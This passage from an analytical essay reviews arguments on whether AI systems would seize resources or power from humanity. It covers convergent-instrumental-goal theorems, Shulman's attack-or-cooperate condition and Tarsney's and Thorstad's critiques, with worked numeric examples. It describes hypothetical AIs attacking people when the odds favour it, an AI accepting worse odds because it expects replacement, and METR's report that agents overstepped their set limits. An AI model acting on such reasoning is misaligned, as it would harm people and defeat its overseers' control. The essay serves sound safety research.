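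Nobody knows how large such an operation would have to be. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He adds that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Diego Caleiro, a reader, replies that a group needn't match the whole world economy. He says it might be enough to control the right armies or to steal faster than the economy grows. Christiano thinks AI looks better suited to production than to war, and that others would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let a firm steal theirs.

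Grace also notes that an AI could do more work than all of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because different owners might control its copies. Such an advantage depends on the resources held by a single agent, or by several acting together.

Nothing in economics ensures that an AI will stop expanding before it becomes dangerous. Suppose an AI values every unit of work equally and faces a supply elasticity of 0.5. If better software lets each bundle do 13 times as much work, the stopping-size formula gives 3.6 times as many bundles and 47 times as much work. An AI that had stopped at 3 percent of the dangerous level would then exceed that level, unless its rivals had improved as well.

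### Cheap lunches

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would try to gather resources, whatever their goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, set out to prove a version of this claim. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there. Its utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions' final states, and it always chooses the best available strategy.

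An action in a region is "null" if it produces no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that preserves all the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields more. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

Theorem 1 is about a region whose possible states are all equally good to the agent. If the region offers a cheap lunch that uses only resources an optimal strategy leaves unused, then some optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This is a weak result, since leaving the region alone may be just as good.

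Theorem 2 adds the condition that the lunch is useful, meaning that its proceeds let the agent do better in the other regions than it could without them. Under that condition, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δu be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. The result of Theorem 2 still holds if the proceeds improve the outcome elsewhere by more than Δu. For example, if the state of the region where humans live changes the agent's utility by at most 5, and resources from it would add 8 elsewhere, the agent takes some of them. If they would add only 3, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent takes any.

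All three theorems concern taking only some resources, so a single solar panel in a desert would satisfy them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get the more alarming result from an example they call the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits that can be 0, 1 or X (disordered). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible and gives each region a weight.

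If the human region has zero weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere to use up the energy, the agent burns all of the region's bits except possibly one. If the region has a positive weight, the agent either burns the bits or sets them to 1, again with at most one exception, even though the humans might have wanted some 0s.

Burning a bit uses no energy, so the hundredth bit is as easy for the agent to take as the first. If resistance made each bit harder to take than the last, the agent could stop early. Suppose the human region has 100 bits, there are 100 zeros elsewhere, energy can come in fractions, and taking the k-th bit uses k/4 units of energy. The agent then gains a net 0.75 units from the first bit, 0.5 from the second and 0.25 from the third. It breaks even on the fourth, so it has no reason to take the 97 bits after the third.

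If the agent can permanently end all resistance by spending 20 units at the start, it burns all 100 bits and comes out 80 units ahead, compared with 1.5 units for taking three bits and stopping. So a rising cost curve protects most of the region only if the agent can't spend resources to get past it. Coalitions that collapse after a few defeats have the same weakness.

### What the proof leaves out

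Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal definition of a cheap lunch requires every step to preserve the resources put in. This excludes their own example, solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and return it only later. It would also exclude fighting a war. The theorem is easy to repair, since an agent that maximises utility will accept an early loss for a larger gain later. But the repaired theorem would have to compare the total loss with the total gain, and the four-premise argument is about that comparison.

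A more serious limitation of the model is that each region develops separately. What happens in one region can affect only the resources the agent has sent there, so one discovery cannot expose the entire operation, and regions cannot ally against the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model handles other agents only if the main agent can already predict how its actions will turn out.

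They also acknowledge that cost matters. Anyone arguing that an AI with no preferences about humans would leave them alone, they write, would have to show that the resources in the human region are not worth the cost of acquiring them. They find this implausible because the Earth is rich in energy. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold about 100 million joules of chemical energy.

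The living matter on a square metre holds 28 kilowatt-hours of energy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is worth less than $3, and the agent can burn it only once. To run a one-gigawatt data centre for a year, the agent would have to strip about 315 square kilometres, even if it wasted no energy. Solar panels that captured a fifth of the sunlight would yield more, about $20 worth of electricity per square metre each year.

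These figures measure what the land would yield, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares are right that the yield is considerable. But the concession was about cost, and joules per square metre don't measure what it would take to remove the people who live there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also cite the surplus that humans have readily gained from the biosphere. But humans met no organised resistance from forests and rivers, and taking land from other people often required a war.

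Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that if an AI could rearrange the human region in a way that humans could not prevent, resistance would use up few or none of its resources. This is true, but such an AI would already be past the dangerous size. The theorems do not cover whether acquisition costs would have stopped it before it reached that size.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticises the model on other grounds. Almost any decision-maker sometimes moves resources from one place to another, so an AI would unsurprisingly make some such tradeoffs at humanity's expense. The claim that these tradeoffs would be large enough to disempower humanity permanently needs a further argument. The model also takes the weight on the human region as given. If the AI's designers made that weight high, the theorems would imply that resources flow into the region. This is a fair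 reply to anyone who assumes a low weight, but it gives little reassurance to designers who aren't sure what weights their training has produced.

### Goals that an AI can nearly finish

The value of a further bundle depends on the goal. Some goals are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how well an agent can achieve them. For example, an AI might have a single task whose success is worth 1 to it, and a 10 percent chance of failing with its present resources. Each further bundle halves that chance and costs 0.001, in the same units as the value of success.

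The first bundle reduces the AI's chance of failure from 10 percent to 5 percent, a gain of 0.05, and the k-th bundle adds a gain of 0.1/2^k. The sixth is worth about 0.0016 and the seventh about 0.0008, so the AI takes six. It spends 0.006 in total and reduces its chance of failure to 0.16 percent.

If bundles cost a thousandth as much, the AI acquires sixteen. Each halving of the price adds only about one bundle, so the AI's operation does not become very large even when resources are very cheap.

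This depends on how quickly the chance of failure falls. If k bundles reduce it to 0.1/(1 + k), the k-th is worth 0.1/(k(k + 1)). The AI then takes 9 bundles at the original price and 315 at a thousandth of it. Dividing the price by some factor multiplies the AI's holdings by roughly the square root of that factor. The first pattern might describe backup copies that fail independently, and the second a search for ever rarer dangers.

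The price of a bundle doesn't have to rise in either case. Any positive cost, however small, eventually exceeds the gain from another bundle, so an AI with a bounded goal can stop even when supply is perfectly flat. If the price is exactly zero, a limit on the goal is not enough by itself, and the AI also needs something to lose by continuing. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of another part of Bostrom's book, describes an AI that wants to make just ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, becoming more certain that there really are ten is still better than doing nothing.

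If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, values each one equally and has constant returns to scale, only rising costs can stop its expansion. If each bundle makes 1,000 paperclips and the k-th costs the equivalent of k paperclips, the AI stops at 1,000 bundles. If each bundle costs a thousandth as much, it stops at a million. Its holdings grow 1,000-fold, while the same fall in cost multiplied the holdings of the AIs with bounded goals by only 2.7 and 35.

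### Cooperation or aggression

A large seizure is an all-or-nothing choice, so it doesn't fit the pattern of buying one bundle at a time. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, compares an AI's expected utility from cooperating with people to its expected utility from attacking them, which might succeed or fail. Let C be the value of cooperating, S the value of a successful attack, F the value of a failed one and p the chance of success. The AI does better by attacking if

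p > (C − F)/(S − F).

If success is worth 1, failure 0 and cooperation 0.5, the AI attacks only if it has a better than even chance of succeeding. Shulman concludes that an AI that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, is less threatening than an analysis of very powerful AI would suggest, because it is less likely to win and therefore has less motive to try.

After taking six bundles peacefully, the AI with the bounded goal already has a 99.84 percent chance of succeeding at its task, so fighting would be worthwhile only if it were even more certain of winning. But if cooperation gives the paperclip maximiser a thousandth of the resources it could seize, fighting is worthwhile at any chance of winning above 0.1 percent, so it might attack even if it expected to lose. An AI with little to lose, such as one that expects its developers to replace it soon, would also accept lower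 odds.

Shulman's suggestions follow from the same comparison. Developers who can't make AI systems reliably safe could at least build ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy. People could also credibly promise to reward cooperation more, which would raise C. They would have to give something up to do this, and an AI would have to believe the promise. The promise would do little to restrain a system whose goals call for taking everything.

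### The temptation of near-absolute power

Human beings also face costs when they try to take over. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post on the same chapter that Grace summarises, quotes Bostrom's list of reasons why an agent with a decisive advantage might not use it: bounded utility functions, decision rules that do not maximise anything, uncertainty, coordination problems and the costs of a takeover. Conspirators, for example, have to worry about being overthrown by a smaller group among themselves. At the end of the Second World War, only the United States had nuclear weapons, but the moral, economic, political and human costs of a nuclear war for world domination would have been too high.

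According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expects these obstacles to restrain a superintelligent AI less than a group of people. Copies of one AI might not plot against each other, and an AI might feel no horror at killing. One of Grace's readers, writing as Larks, adds that a government would probably refuse an even bet between ruling the world and being destroyed, but an AI that did not mind risk might accept it. These points are plausible, but they concern how an agent feels about the obstacles. Enemy air defences would still inflict the same losses on an AI as they would have on the United States.

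Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power by representing an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. Each plan the agent could follow gives some probability to every possible outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose among a wider range of such probabilities. Tarsney then treats the agent's final goals as random, to represent knowing nothing about them, and asks what the agent would choose.

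If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose it. If it expands the range of possible outcomes in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Gaining money, energy or computing power comes close to doing this. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents will do. An agent that likes nearly every outcome mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones, while one that dislikes nearly every outcome wants a better chance at the few good ones.

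An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome it likes, so no situation is better for any goal. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless seeking it was very costly or their prospects were already very good. In a world with many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power and seeking more power is risky, we can infer much less about how an AI will behave from the fact that power is useful.

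Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power if its chance of success were limited and failure would be very bad for it. As a rough illustration, suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the agent's utility for each is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent does nothing, each outcome has a one in three chance. If it tries to take control, it gets its favourite outcome with probability p and otherwise its least favourite.

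Rescale the utilities so that the worst outcome is worth 0, the best 1 and the middle one m. Doing nothing is then worth (1 + m)/3, and trying is worth p, minus whatever the attempt itself costs. Since m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the share of agents that try is as follows:

| Chance of success | Share that try, no other cost | Share that try, attempt costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
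| 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | 80% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

In this example, a cost equal to a tenth of everything the agent could gain or lose raises the chance of success that each agent requires by only ten percentage points. This deters many agents when the odds are about even, but none when the odds are good. An AI that kept getting stronger would eventually reach the required chance of success, so the cost would delay its attempt rather than prevent it.

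### Wanting power and wanting a catastrophic amount

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. The weakest, Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit adds that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity in a way that amounted to an existential catastrophe.

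Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but that he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. He counts harm to others as a cost to himself, so the acquisition cost of the bank's money is high for him even if the money is easy to take. An AI that cared about people would likewise face steeply rising acquisition costs long before it met any resistance. The third premise could therefore be true because of the AI's values, even if chips and electricity were still cheap.

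How much such values would restrain an AI depends on how much weight it gives them relative to everything else it wants. Thorstad describes two ways they could fail. The AI might give human disempowerment much too little weight, or it might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. If disempowering humanity counts as a loss of one million and each bundle adds 1, an AI with a linear goal would accept the loss to gain more than a million bundles, but a bounded goal worth at most 1 in total could never outweigh it.

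Thorstad doubts that AI systems will go wrong to this extent. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understood the objection, unlike the literal-minded machines in older stories. It is weaker evidence of how a model would act, since METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped the limits set for them, though not to gain long-term power.

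Thorstad's other main target is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They show that, for most reward functions, actions that keep more options open tend to be the best ones, so an agent will usually avoid a state in which it is permanently switched off. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Since Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, the same reasoning implies that most agents would go there and stay. A sensible agent would presumably see little difference between many of those options, so the number of options a resource opens up is a poor measure of what an agent would give up to get it.

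These objections leave a gap in the case for catastrophe, but they don't show that an AI would stop expanding. They are primarily negative, as Tarsney observes of Thorstad's earlier work. Anyone relying on acquisition costs for safety would have to show that an AI's holdings will stay below the dangerous level, which Thorstad doesn't try to do.

### When the AI can change channel

An AI that can make its own inputs or switch to a cheaper way of getting them can avoid rising costs, though few operations could do either today. An AI would have to buy, borrow or steal a great deal before it could make everything itself, so the steepest costs would come early. These costs might delay full self-sufficiency for years, but they would stop the AI permanently only if it could never afford them or didn't value what it would gain enough to pay them.

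Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat trade and force as two ways to acquire resources. Their agent trades and cooperates only while doing so brings in more than taking the resources would. They accept that trade may well be the easiest way for an AI to get resources from humans, as long as the AI isn't much more powerful than all of humanity. People can therefore steer an AI toward trade by keeping it easier than seizure.

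The AI might also go elsewhere. Computers may be easier to cool in space, and solar panels in the asteroid belt could collect far more sunlight than panels on the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI could take those resources and the Earth's as well. Whether it would take both depends on what limits its expansion. If it has only 100 robots, and each produces 10 units in the asteroid belt or 4 on the Earth, it sends them all to the belt. Once it can build more robots for 3 units each, it gains by sending some to both places, because even a robot on the Earth produces 1 unit more than it took to build. The Earth is then safe only if resistance there takes away more than 1 unit per robot.
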